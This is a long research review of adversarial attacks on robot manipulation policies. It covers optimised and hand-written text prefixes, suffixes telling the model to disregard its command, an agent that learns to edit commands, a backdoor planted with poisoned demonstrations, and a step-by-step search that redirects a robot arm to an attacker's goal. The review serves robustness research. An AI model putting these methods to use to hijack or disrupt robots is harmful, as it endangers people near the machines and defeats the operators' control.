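| Scene Understanding: put objects of one texture into a container of another | 0.0 | 0.9 | 75.1 | +74.2 |
| Rotate: turn an object by a stated angle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 63.8 | +63.3 |
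| Novel Noun: learn two made-up names, then put one object into the other | 0.0 | 0.7 | 19.8 | +19.1 |
| Manipulate Old Neighbour: put an object away, then the one that was beside it | 23.5 | 14.2 | 29.8 | +15.6 |
| Follow Order: stack objects as a series of pictures shows | 23.0 | 14.9 | 26.0 | +11.1 |
| Novel Adjective: learn a made-up comparative, then put away the object it fits | 0.0 | 1.1 | 10.4 | +9.3 |
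| Twist: infer an angle from pictures, then turn objects by it | 82.0 | 84.7 | 85.6 | +0.9 |
| Sweep without Exceeding: push objects into an area without crossing a line | 7.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | +0.9 |
| Pick in Order then Restore: move an object between containers and back | 57.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 | +0.4 |
| Rearrange then Restore: match a picture of the table, then undo the changes | 43.5 | 65.1 | 54.7 | −10.4 |
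| Rearrange: match a picture of the table | 0.0 | 28.2 | 13.8 | −14.4 |
| Average | 18.5 | 20.8 | 47.1 | +26.3 |

The average net effect is 26.3 points, but about nine tenths of it comes from the top four tasks. The median task has a net effect of 11.1 points.

The search used one episode of Visual Manipulation, while the test on that task used hundreds, with the objects in other places. Its 81.1 points are therefore evidence of transfer between scenes and between commands built on one template. The average net effect over the other 12 tasks, about 21.7 points, is the fairer measure of transfer between tasks.

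The prefixes from the other two searches did most of their damage on the same four tasks.

| Search method | Net effect, all 13 tasks | Four most affected tasks | Other nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | +14.5 | +37.8 | +4.1 |
| Momentum GCG | +18.8 | +59.9 | +0.5 |
| Full method | +26.3 | +77.3 | +3.6 |

At 25 tokens, all of the full method's advantage over plain GCG came from four tasks, and plain GCG did slightly better on the other nine. The full method's prefixes did more damage on tasks where VIMA was already vulnerable, but they didn't work on a wider range of tasks.

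### Why two of the net effects are negative

A negative net effect means that the optimised prefix did less harm than a random one, not that it helped the robot. Without a prefix, the 200-million-parameter VIMA completed every Rearrange episode in the evaluation by Jiang and colleagues. It failed 28.2% of the time with a random prefix and 13.8% with an optimised one. This can happen because the search computed its loss only on a Visual Manipulation demonstration, so it could discard tokens that disrupt Rearrange without raising that loss.

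Optimised text can also make Rearrange fail more often. Plain GCG's prefixes, from the same demonstration, raised its failure rate to 48.2%, 20 points above the rate with the random prefix. They also had a net effect of 13.3 points on Rearrange then Restore.

Such results are hard to interpret because there were so few prefixes. If each seed used a different random string, the same 28.2% average could come from one string that made the arm fail 85% of Rearrange episodes and two that were harmless. The baseline for this task could therefore depend heavily on a single string.

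The same arithmetic, again assuming one prefix per seed, gives more confidence in the largest effects. On Same Shape, the arm failed 443 of 450 episodes, so each of the three optimised prefixes must have caused failure in at least 95% of its 150 episodes. Each prefix must also have caused failure in at least 45% of episodes on Visual Manipulation and 25% on Scene Understanding, where random prefixes caused almost no failures. At least two prefixes must have worked on Rotate. But on Novel Noun, a single prefix with a 59% failure rate could account for the 19.8% average. The net effects on Twist, Sweep without Exceeding and Pick in Order then Restore are all below one percentage point, well within the variation expected from 450 episodes.

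### Comparison with an undisturbed command

Compared with no prefix, the optimised prefix raised the average failure rate by nearly 29 points, while a random prefix raised it by only about 2. The random prefix's effect was close to that of random word swaps (3.3 points) and to the 3.0 points that Jiang and colleagues measured for one more distracting object on the table.

These comparisons between papers are rough. On Manipulate Old Neighbour, Follow Order and Pick in Order then Restore, the arm failed 8 to 11 points less often with a random prefix than it did with no prefix in the earlier evaluation. The two evaluations probably differed in some detail of the set-up, since random text is unlikely to have improved the policy. A difference of 10 points between them on a single task therefore means little. A random prefix is the better baseline partly because Zhao and colleagues ran it in the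 same experiment as the optimised prefix.

### What might the four vulnerable tasks share?

Zhao and colleagues do not explain why the effect is concentrated in a few tasks. The command templates that Jiang and colleagues published suggest some possible reasons, but these are inferences from 13 tasks, made after seeing the results.

A prefix can do a lot of damage only on tasks that the model usually completes without it. With the command intact, VIMA completes at least 97% of episodes on each of the four most affected tasks, but it rarely completes Twist, so a prefix can do almost no damage there. High initial success doesn't guarantee a large drop, however, because VIMA also completes every episode of Rearrange, Novel Noun and Novel Adjective with the command intact, and prefixes affect those tasks less.

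Similar wording is another possible explanation, but two tasks count against it. Visual Manipulation, Scene Understanding and Same Shape all have commands that begin with "Put" and end with an object going into a container. Rotate has a different verb and no container, yet its net effect is 63.3 points. Pick in Order then Restore is a clearer counterexample. Its command opens with almost the same sentence as Visual Manipulation, then asks the arm to return the object to its original container. The arm completed 54% of these episodes under a random prefix, so the optimised prefix had plenty of room to lower the success rate, but its net effect was 0.4 points.

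All four commands have the same form, a single sentence that asks for one kind of action and states in words what the arm should do with the objects. Novel Noun involves nearly the same physical task as Visual Manipulation, but its command defines two made-up nouns, each with a picture, before giving the instruction. The net effect drops from 81.1 points on Visual Manipulation to 19.1 on Novel Noun. Perhaps 25 stray tokens strongly affect a command of half a dozen words but have less influence on a longer one. The definitions between the prefix and the instruction may also reduce the prefix's effect in some other way.

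Some of the less affected tasks give the policy information about the goal beyond the wording of the command. Rearrange and Follow Order show the desired result in pictures. In Sweep without Exceeding, the arm holds a spatula instead of a suction cup, and each observation tells VIMA which tool it has. No other training task uses the spatula, so the policy could tell from the tool alone that it should sweep, but it would still need the command to know which objects to push and how many.

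Plain GCG's prefixes did substantial damage on Rearrange, which weakens this account, since a picture of the goal evidently doesn't protect the policy against every prefix. One could test the account directly by putting a harmless definition in front of the Visual Manipulation command, or by shortening the Novel Noun command, and then measuring the net effect of the same prefix again.

### Longer prefixes

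The full method's average ASR rose with prefix length, from 33.8% at 10 tokens to 47.1% at 25 and 68.8% at 48. Subtracting the random rate of 20.8%, which barely depends on length, leaves about 13, 26 and 48 points, or roughly one point per token.

This gain must come from how the search uses the additional positions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can change more of the input can do more damage. However, the search's 300 steps allow an average of 30 changes per position in a 10-token prefix but only about six in a 48-token prefix. The 48-token prefixes may therefore be further from the best possible string than the short ones, and a longer search could make them stronger.

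Longer prefixes did not help every method, as the attack success rate of momentum GCG levelled off beyond 25 tokens. At 10 tokens, the best of the earlier methods reached only 24.2%, barely more than a random prefix.

The 48-token average also implies that longer prefixes carried over to more tasks, so the effect's concentration in four tasks is partly due to the shorter prefix length. Even if the 48-token prefixes made the arm fail every episode of those four tasks, it must have failed about 55% of episodes on the other nine for the average over all 13 to reach 68.8%. On those nine, the arm failed 29% of episodes under a 25-token random prefix and 33% under a 25-token optimised one. If random prefixes affect these tasks about equally at both lengths, the 48-token optimised prefixes raised the failure rate there by at least 26 points over random prefixes, compared with 3.6 points for the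 25-token ones.

### Transfer to the smaller VIMA

The attack was more successful on the 92-million-parameter VIMA than on the larger model used in the search, although transfer usually weakens an attack. With 10 tokens, the ASR was 52.2% on the smaller model and 33.8% on the larger one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may be more susceptible because of its size.

Jiang and colleagues report that the smaller model succeeds in 79.3% of episodes at this level of the benchmark without an attack, so it fails in 20.7%. The transferred prefix raised that failure rate by about 31 points. The larger model fails in 18.5% of episodes without an attack, and its failure rate rose by about 15 points under attack. The smaller model's higher ASR is therefore not an artefact of a weaker policy, at least on average.

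A second baseline shows how uncertain this correction is. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 92-million-parameter VIMA to compare with their own policy in *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning*. They gave VIMA the true object outlines instead of a detector's estimates, and it succeeded in 87.2% of episodes, with 200 episodes per task. Measured from that baseline, the prefix added about 39 percentage points to the failure rate.

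The two papers' results differ far more on single tasks than on average. On Manipulate Old Neighbour, Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 88.0%, while Jiang and colleagues reported 40.5%. Perfect outlines probably don't explain the whole gap, because Jiang and colleagues found that their detector reduced the 200-million-parameter model's performance very little. Two copies of a policy with the same size and design can evidently have quite different weaknesses. Measuring the net effect reliably for the 92-million-parameter model would require testing a random prefix and an optimised one on the same copy, in the same set-up. Zhao and colleagues do report that their method beat all the baseline attacks on that model, including a random prefix.

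Two models are too few to show that small size causes susceptibility. Jiang and colleagues trained seven versions, from 2 million to 200 million parameters, and released their pretrained models. Their average success rates at this level all lie between 76.5% and 81.5%, so the baselines are similar enough for a useful comparison. If small size is the cause, the same prefix should do more damage as the models shrink. Running the search on the smaller model and transferring the result to the larger one would also help distinguish a prefix that transfers well from a model that is easy to disrupt.

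### Harder scenes, other models and later work

All of these results come from Level 1 of VIMA-Bench, which changes only where the objects are placed. Level 2 combines familiar objects and textures in new ways, Level 3 introduces new objects and textures, and Level 4 introduces new tasks. Level 1 is the closest to VIMA's training data, and Zhao and colleagues chose it partly because they expected this to make it the hardest to attack.

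The word-swapping test by Jiang and colleagues loosely fits that expectation, since swaps reduced the success rate by 4.2% of its original value at Level 1 and by 7.2% at Level 4. The baseline would matter more for an attack measured at Level 4, because the largest VIMA fails 51.4% of those episodes without any interference.

A more capable policy would be a better test of cross-task transfer. Li and colleagues' policy succeeds in at least 94% of episodes on each of the 13 Level 1 tasks, and in every Twist episode. That leaves room for a prefix to cause failures on every task, so a net effect near zero would be evidence of resistance. With VIMA, a near-zero effect on Twist shows only that the arm was already failing without the prefix.

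Zhao and colleagues attacked two models, both from the VIMA family, and ran all their experiments in simulation. They name the lack of physical tests as a limitation. They also do not sort failures by type, so the ASR counts an arm that knocks into the wrong object the same as one that runs out of steps. These failures could pose very different levels of danger to people nearby.

No one appears to have published a replication of the VIMA result. Later text attacks have mostly targeted vision-language-action models and used other kinds of text, such as the hand-written prefixes in *When Alignment Fails*. *SABER* (2026) alters instructions without access to the model and reduces task success by an average of 20.6% across several such models. As in VIMA, some tasks were much more vulnerable than others, but the pattern differed. In LIBERO, a simulated suite of robot-arm tasks, SABER's attacks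 caused more failures in the groups that demand planning than in those that mainly test recognising objects and positions. In VIMA, short single-sentence commands were the most vulnerable.

Image attacks provide broader evidence of transfer. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) optimised a single visual patch that carried over between models, tasks and camera viewpoints. Their experiments included runs on physical robots. *UniTexture* draws its training examples evenly from several tasks, so its search favours a texture that works on all of them, whereas the search for the VIMA prefixes did not favour prefixes that work across tasks.

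## How do newer robot models respond to text added to a command?

Newer robot models differ widely in how they respond to added text. In one set of simulated tasks, adding two ordinary English words after the command cut one model's success rate from 87.4% to 11.4%, while adding 32 such words left another's at 99.2%. Researchers have tested these models with suffixes, hand-written prefixes, small edits and blank commands. The tests also show when a policy needs the words, which affects how much damage a change to the text can do.

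### The four LIBERO suites

Most of these tests use LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm handles household objects. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes its Spatial, Object and Goal suites, which have ten tasks each, and a suite of ten multi-step tasks that most papers call Long.

| Suite | Example of a task | What changes from task to task |
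|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put the bowl that is next to the ramekin on the plate | The layout, and which bowl is the right one |
| Object | Put the alphabet soup in the basket | The layout, and which object to pick up |
| Goal | Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | Only the goal |
| Long | Put both the alphabet soup and the cream cheese in the basket | The sequence of steps |

All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, as *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) explains, so the policy needs the command to identify the task. In Object and Spatial, the layout differs between tasks, so a policy could learn to recognise the task from the picture.

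### Text attacks on OpenVLA

Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe suffixes for producing chosen movements. In November 2025, *When Alignment Fails* introduced VLA-Fool, a wider collection of attacks on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. Its text attacks include a suffix with an instruction to disregard the command, a suffix of random code, a hand-written prefix that gives the model a hostile role, and GCG.

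The table shows failure rates in percent. The first row comes from OpenVLA's success rates with unaltered commands, as listed in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Text | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered command | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| GCG | 73.8 | 80.0 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
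| Random-code suffix | 69.1 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Overriding suffix | 69.1 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| Hand-written prefix | 23.8 | 63.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 40.5 |

VLA-Fool's failure rates include failures that would happen without an attack. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a normal success rate of 76.5% for OpenVLA, which means it fails 23.5% of the time without an attack. Subtracting those failures reduces the prefix's effect from 40.5 to about 17 percentage points, and GCG's to about 56.

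Most of the prefix's 17-point increase in failures comes from Object, where the arm failed about 52 points more often than usual. The increases on Spatial and Goal are 9 and 13 points, small enough to be due to chance. On Long, the arm failed slightly less often with the prefix than OpenVLA normally does.

The samples are small. *When Alignment Fails* reports five trials per task, which would make 50 episodes in a suite of ten tasks. Every rate would then be an even whole-number percentage, but most are not. Nearly all the rates are consistent with 42 episodes for Spatial and Goal, 30 for Object and 24 for Long. With so few episodes, the rate for a single suite could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more.

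Different time limits also complicate the comparison. VLA-Fool stops an episode after 200 steps, while *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) uses limits of 220 steps for Spatial, 280 for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. The shorter limit should matter most on Long, where the six newer models in *SABER* took 355 steps on average with unaltered commands. Yet OpenVLA completed 58.5% of Long episodes under VLA-Fool's prefix, more than the 53.7% it normally completes, so the set-ups must differ in other ways. VLA-Fool's results include no run with unaltered commands to serve as a baseline.

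The random-code suffix needed no search, but it did about 3 points more damage than GCG. In VIMA, by contrast, random text had almost no effect. The random code is an imperfect baseline for GCG because the example in *When Alignment Fails* also contains a plain order to ignore everything, and the model may have responded to its meaning.

The suffixes and the prefix differ in content as well as position, so these results do not establish that the end of a command is more vulnerable than the beginning.

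*When Alignment Fails* also tests four versions of GCG that each make a particular kind of word substitution within the command. Replacing object names with vague terms such as "the item" produced an average failure rate of 74.1%. Changing colours, sizes or materials produced 56.4%, adding negations or comparisons 52.3%, and blurring spatial terms 39.9%. Some of these edits remove information that anyone would need, so a person might also pick up the wrong object if the command no longer named it.

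None of these attacks used a universal prefix. The word-swapping searches each began with one command, and the prefix and suffixes were not optimised. OpenVLA is unusually sensitive to wording. When Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite the commands, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8%. The rate for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that outputs continuous movements, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. Results for OpenVLA may therefore overstate the effect of text on newer models.

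### An agent that learns to edit commands

*SABER*, from March 2026, tests six newer models, all with success rates above 90% on LIBERO under standard evaluation. Its attacker is a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that edits the command with tools for changing single characters, replacing or removing words, and inserting clauses. The attacker may use these tools up to four times and change up to 200 characters per episode.

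The attacker learned by trial and error against π0.5. In each round, the simulator ran the robot once with the original command and once with the edited one. If the first run succeeded and the second failed, the attacker received a reward, minus a penalty for conspicuous edits. Training used seven tasks from each suite, 28 in total. The test used the other three tasks from each suite, with five episodes per task on each model.

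The average fall in success of 20.6 points already excludes ordinary failures, because it compares runs with and without the edits.

| Suite | Average fall in success | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8.9 points | 6.6 to 13.3 |
| Object | 8.9 points | 0 to 20.0 |
| Goal | 48.9 points | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| Long | 15.5 points | 6.6 to 26.7 |

Each model ran only 15 episodes per suite, so one episode changes a model's result by 6.7 percentage points. Differences between individual models are therefore unreliable, but the high figure for Goal is not due to one model, since even the least affected model lost a third of its Goal episodes.

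The attack worked about as well on models it was not trained against. Task success fell by 16.7 points on π0.5 and by 15.0 to 26.7 points on the other five. The attacker writes a new edit for each command, so the method of editing transfers between models, rather than a fixed string as with a universal prefix.

Training the attacker added little to the effect. GPT-5 mini, using the same tools without any training on robots, lowered success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker. The trained attacker changed fewer than half as many characters, so training mainly made the edits less noticeable. Any capable language model that can rewrite commands could probably do much of the same damage.

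A second version of the attacker learned to cause constraint violations, such as collisions and excessive force. Violations rose to 2.6 times their usual number on the Goal suite but barely changed on the Spatial and Object suites.

### When the picture makes the words redundant

The gap between suites has a simple explanation. If the scene alone suggests the task, a policy can succeed while ignoring the command, and corrupting the words does little. One can state this precisely with a bound from information theory:

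$$I(A;\,L \mid O) \;\le\; H(L \mid O)$$

The left side measures how much the command $L$ reveals about the expert's action $A$ to a policy that already has the image $O$. The right side measures how uncertain the command remains given the image. If each layout in the training data appears with only one command, the right side is zero, and imitation learning does not train the policy to use the words. At the start of a Goal episode, ten commands are possible. If they are equally common, the uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, and only the words can remove it. Once the arm starts reaching for an object, the image narrows the choice.

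*LangForce* (2026) calls relying on the image a "vision shortcut". LIBERO makes this shortcut easy. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* that in six of the ten Object tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 standard starting states. Those places are within 0.7 mm of where the object was in the training demonstrations. The training data for other VLAs may encourage the same shortcut. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA datasets in which fewer than 2% of instructions were linguistically unique.

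The most direct test is to remove the command. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank command, its success on the Object tasks was largely unchanged. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a similar test in which researchers replaced a command to put the salad dressing in the basket with a meaningless string of letters. The arm followed nearly the same path and still grasped the salad dressing. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm grasped at the empty space where the dressing usually stood.

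Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on Long. This is surprising, because a policy without a command should have to guess on Goal. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, found that success on Goal collapsed when they blanked the commands for π0.5 and its predecessor π0. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Suite | π0, normal command | π0, blank | π0.5, normal command | π0.5, blank |
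|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.8 | 29.8 | 95.4 | 65.0 |
| Object | 98.8 | 41.2 | 98.4 | 51.8 |
| Goal | 95.8 | 4.6 | 97.2 | 11.4 |
| Long | 85.2 | 25.2 | 89.6 | 72.0 |

π0.5's 11.4% on Goal is close to the 10% it would get by carrying out one of the ten tasks at random. On Long, it still completed 72% of episodes with no command. Replacing every command with "do something" gave similar results, with 10.8% on Goal and 72.8% on Long.

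These figures also show that the models rely only partly on the shortcut. On Object, the layout is enough to identify the task, yet both models lost about half their successes or more when the command was blank. Perhaps a blank command is so unlike the training commands that it disrupts the policy by itself.

Replacing the command with one from another task avoids this problem, because the policy receives a normal sentence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested this with OpenVLA-OFT. The robot carried out the new command in 97% of trials when only the command identified the task, but in none when the layout of the scene identified it. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene gave almost the same results (98% and 0%), so the difference does not depend on training a separate model for each.

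Fei and colleagues found the same on Object. When they changed the command to name a different object in the same scene, success on the new task fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. The behaviour varies between models, though. In the scenes where OpenVLA-OFT never obeyed the swapped command, Xie and Alanwar found that π0.5 obeyed it 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time, which leaves about 30% for the original task.

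SABER's results fit this account well, with large effects on Goal and small ones on Object and Spatial. But part of the effect on Goal may come from policies correctly following altered commands. SABER's tools can replace words and swap attributes, so an edited command may name a different object or place. A policy that followed such a command exactly would fail the original task, and the attack would count as a success.

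Results from Zhan and colleagues hint that particular words matter a great deal on Goal. Shuffling the word order there lowered π0.5's success only from 97.2% to 94.8%, but replacing the names of objects with roundabout descriptions cut it to 30.4%. *SABER* reports that its trained attacker came to favour edits to single words, which may be effective for the same reason. A prefix leaves all the original words in place, so SABER's success on Goal is weak evidence that a prefix would be as effective.

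### Ordinary words can also cause failure

Ide and colleagues tested whether policies ignore redundant words by adding neutral English words, such as "perhaps" and "meanwhile", to the ends of Object commands. They ran each of eight models on 500 episodes at each length. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | No words added | 2 words | 8 words | 32 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.4 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
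| SmolVLA | 69.0 | 37.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| π0.5 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 66.8 |
| π0 | 65.4 | 60.6 | 64.8 | 59.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| EVO-1 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 84.6 |

Added text sharply lowered the success of SmolVLA and SmolVLA-LP, a version of SmolVLA with further training on LIBERO-Plus data. π0.5 lost 16.4 points at the longest length of added text, and the other five models stayed within 6 points of their original success at every length. The choice of words hardly mattered. Pairs drawn at random from a list of 200 ordinary words lowered SmolVLA's success by 36.3 points and SmolVLA-LP's by 69.1, and changed the other six models' success by at most 4.5 points on average.

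An attacker could disable either SmolVLA model without optimising the added text, so any test of an optimised string on these models needs a random-text baseline.

These models can evidently follow instructions, even though extra text in a command can make them fail. When Ide and colleagues gave them the command for a different task on Goal, the models they tested completed the new task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes and never completed the original one. Yet adding two neutral words after a normal Goal command lowered success by 61.6 percentage points for SmolVLA and 51.2 for SmolVLA-LP.

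Stray text like this has already affected a published benchmark. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, lighting and other conditions of LIBERO tasks. Its software adds the numbers for these settings to the end of 84.7% of the commands, so the models receive them as part of the instruction. When Ide and colleagues removed them, SmolVLA-LP's success rate on the Object suite rose from 7.3% to 59.0%. The eight models outside the SmolVLA family changed by at most 8.2 points on any suite. Low scores that seemed to show sensitivity to lighting or camera angle were therefore partly due to the added text.

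Ide and colleagues tested whether the settings themselves caused the loss by replacing them with the same number of neutral words on a sample of 100 variants per suite. The neutral words caused most of the same loss, so the harm came mainly from the presence of extra words and not from their content.

Zhan and colleagues found another sign that strange text can be worse than none. They replaced each word of a command with a mask marker with 80% probability. On average, π0 succeeded in 7.8% of episodes with masked commands, compared with 25.2% with blank ones. The masked commands still contained a few of the original words, which gave π0 more information than a blank, so the markers themselves must have done harm. π0.5 did slightly better with masked commands (55.5%) than with blank ones (50.1%).

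Another test by Zhan and colleagues comes closer to a prefix. They rewrote Goal commands to include irrelevant remarks, such as an opening clause about getting a steady hold. Success fell from 95.8% to 55.8% for π0, but only from 97.2% to 93.2% for π0.5. The rewriting also changed some of the original wording, although π0 still succeeded 91.4% of the time when commands were only lightly reworded.

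Added text can therefore cause failure even where the scene makes the command redundant. This may be why VLA-Fool's hand-written prefix did the most damage on Object, the reverse of SABER's pattern. SABER's edits can remove words that a policy needs, which matters most on Goal. A prefix leaves the original command intact, and its effect seems to depend more on how well each model tolerates unfamiliar text.

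### The untested case

No published study appears to have tested one optimised prefix across many commands on a current VLA. Neither *SABER* nor Puthumanaillam and colleagues mention one in their reviews of earlier attacks. Ide and colleagues added words that disrupted all kinds of commands, but they chose the words without optimisation and varied them from command to command.

X-VLA, MolmoAct2 and VLA-JEPA would be good models for testing optimised prefixes. They complete at least 99% of Object episodes with or without neutral words added to the command, so if an optimised prefix made them fail, neither their usual failure rate nor the presence of extra text could explain it. Goal would be a useful second suite because it has a single scene, so researchers could vary the command while keeping the picture the same.

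## Can altered text make a robot carry out a goal the attacker chose?

In experiments, altered text can make a robot carry out a goal the attacker chose, but so far only when the attacker searches for the text separately for each episode. The main evidence comes from a June 2026 study by Puthumanaillam and colleagues. In their running example, changing one character in "put the bowl on the stove" makes the arm put the bowl on a plate.

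### Why a chosen outcome is harder to produce than failure

An attacker who wants the stove task to fail needs only one error, such as the gripper closing beside the bowl, the arm stopping short or the bowl falling on the way. Getting the bowl onto the plate instead requires the arm to reach the bowl, grasp it, carry it to the plate and release it there, in that order.

If an attack left the arm a 50% chance of completing each of the four stages independently, the stove task would fail in 94% of episodes, a high untargeted ASR. An attack that steered the arm towards the plate with the same 50% chance per stage would succeed in only 6% of episodes. Even at 90% per stage, the bowl would reach the plate only 66% of the time.

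*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in π0.5, planted with two poisoned demonstrations alongside 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. The researchers measured both disruption of the original task and completion of the attacker's task in the same trials, which is rare. On a physical arm, the trigger disrupted the original task in 72 of 80 trials, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 46. So in at least 26 trials, the arm failed at its original task without completing the attacker's.

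Most attacks on VLAs have aimed to make the robot fail at its task, which is easier than making it carry out a goal the attacker chose. *AttackVLA*, which tested the attacks known in late 2025, found that they tended to cause untargeted failures or freeze the arm. The usual measure of attack success also doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes. *When Alignment Fails* defines it as one minus the task success rate, so a robot that drops a bowl on the floor counts the same as one that puts it where the attacker wanted.

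### What counts as redirection

Puthumanaillam and colleagues judge an attack by where the objects are at the end. Let $\tau$ be the altered command and $\xi^{\tau}$ the rollout it produces. The attack succeeds if

$$\tau \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{cp}}, \qquad T(\xi^{\tau}) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad B(\xi^{\tau}) = 0$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the final state meets the attacker's goal (bowl on plate), and $B$ is 1 if it meets the original goal (bowl on stove). The set $\mathcal{T}_{\text{cp}}$ contains the texts that pass four checks and so still count as the original command.

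The altered command may differ from the original by at most 12 character edits. It must be readable, without junk words or strings of symbols. It must not name the attacker's goal, even by a synonym or in a negation, or contain words such as "instead" or "ignore" that override the original. It must also specify the same task. "Put the cup on the stove" fails this requirement because it changes the object, but adding "carefully" to the original command is allowed.

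Software makes all these decisions during the search, and no person reviews each text. For the last check, a program corrects the spelling and extracts the verb, object, relation and destination, which must all match the original command. The original must also be the closest match among the commands the robot accepts, and a language model must classify the task as unchanged. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used human labels to tune the language model's instructions.

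In attacks such as those in *SABER*, a robot may fail the original task because it correctly followed an altered command. But under the four checks, a person would still read the command as a request to use the stove, so the robot's behaviour is clearly an error.

### Why stored images mislead the search

An attacker could record images and actions from a successful run of the chosen task, then search for a text edit that makes the policy choose the recorded actions. However, the edit also changes what the cameras see later. If the first movement leaves the gripper two centimetres from its recorded position, the next image differs from the recorded one, and the recorded action may no longer be right.

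Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, found the same problem with altered images. In one scene, they compared their method with three image perturbations optimised on recorded observations. All three matched the recorded actions more closely than theirs did, but only theirs succeeded when the robot ran. They also note that a low average error can hide a failure at a crucial step, since placing an object more accurately doesn't help if the arm never grasped it.

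Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore test texts in motion and use the policy as its own guide. For any image, they can ask the policy what it would do under the original command, under the attacker's command and under a candidate text. Call these actions $A_b$, $A_t$ and $A_\tau$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the search computes two distances:

$$d_t = \frac{\ell(A_\tau, A_t)}{\ell(A_b, A_t)}, \qquad d_b = \frac{\ell(A_\tau, A_b)}{\ell(A_b, A_t)}$$

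The function $\ell$ is the average squared difference between two sets of actions, counting only the actions the robot executes before it next queries the policy. A text with no effect has $d_t = 1$ and $d_b = 0$. A text that makes the policy act exactly as it would under the attacker's command has $d_t = 0$ and $d_b = 1$. A text that sends the arm in an unrelated direction can make both distances large. The search favors texts whose $d_t$ is small and clearly below $d_b$, so it can separate redirection from disruption. The output loss that Zhao and colleagues used on VIMA rewards only distance from the correct action, which is equivalent to rewarding a large $d_b$.

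In outline, the search works as follows.

1. Run the original command and the attacker's command from the same starting state. Store the images from both runs, with the actions the policy chooses for each image under each command.
2. Generate up to 512 candidate texts, discard those that fail the four checks, and score the rest on the stored images.
3. Run up to 16 promising candidates from the same starting state.
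4. If one succeeds, undo any edits it does not need, testing each shorter version in another run.
5. If none succeeds, add images from up to four of these runs to the store, again with the policy's actions under both commands, and return to step 2. Stop after eight rounds.

Step 5 uses an idea from DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert labels the situations a learner actually gets into. Failed runs are useful here because they can show situations in which a text nearly worked.

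The table shows how much each part contributed for π0.5 on the LIBERO Goal suite. ASR is the share of eligible episodes in which the search found a text that met all three conditions for success.

| Search | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random edits that pass the checks | 11.7% |
| Scoring on a fixed set of images | 54.8% |
| Comparison with the attacker's command only | 71.6% |
| Comparison with both commands, no images added from later runs | 79.3% |
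| Full search | 95.1% |

Adding images from later runs raised the attack success rate by about 16 points. The gain over the fixed-image search was 40 points, but it is unclear how that search differs from the 79.3% version, since Puthumanaillam and colleagues list the same components for both.

They also report that the full search needed only 42 policy queries per success, which does not fit their description of it. In *SABER*, π0.5 took an average of 105 steps to complete an unaltered Goal command. At five steps per query, that is 21 queries per run, so the two runs in step 1 would use all 42. Scoring a single candidate on the images from those runs, with three random samples per image, would take another 126. An attacker would probably need far more queries than reported.

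### How closely must the robot follow the attacker's plan?

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the robot can drift from a run that reaches the attacker's goal. Let $\delta_k$ be the distance between the state under the altered text and the state in that reference run, at replanning step $k$. Both runs start from the same state, so $\delta_0 = 0$. At each later step,

$$\delta_{k+1} \le \alpha\,\delta_k + L_u\,\epsilon_k$$

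and after $K$ steps,

$$\delta_K \le L_u\left(\epsilon_{K-1} + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \alpha^2\,\epsilon_{K-3} + \dots + \alpha^{K-1}\,\epsilon_0\right)$$

The mismatch $\epsilon_k$ is the difference between the policy's action under the altered text and the reference behaviour's action in the same situation. The action sensitivity $L_u$ limits how much a change in the action can change the next state. The growth factor $\alpha$ limits how much an existing deviation can grow in one step.

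Take an action sensitivity of 1, 20 steps and a mismatch of 0.01 at every step. If deviations do not grow ($\alpha = 1$), the final deviation is at most $20 \times 0.01 = 0.20$. If they grow by 10% a step ($\alpha = 1.1$), the limit is

$$0.01 \times \frac{1.1^{20} - 1}{0.1} \approx 0.57$$

In the second case, the first mismatch adds about 0.06 to the total and the last adds only 0.01. The search gives more weight to images from early in a run, when mistakes matter most.

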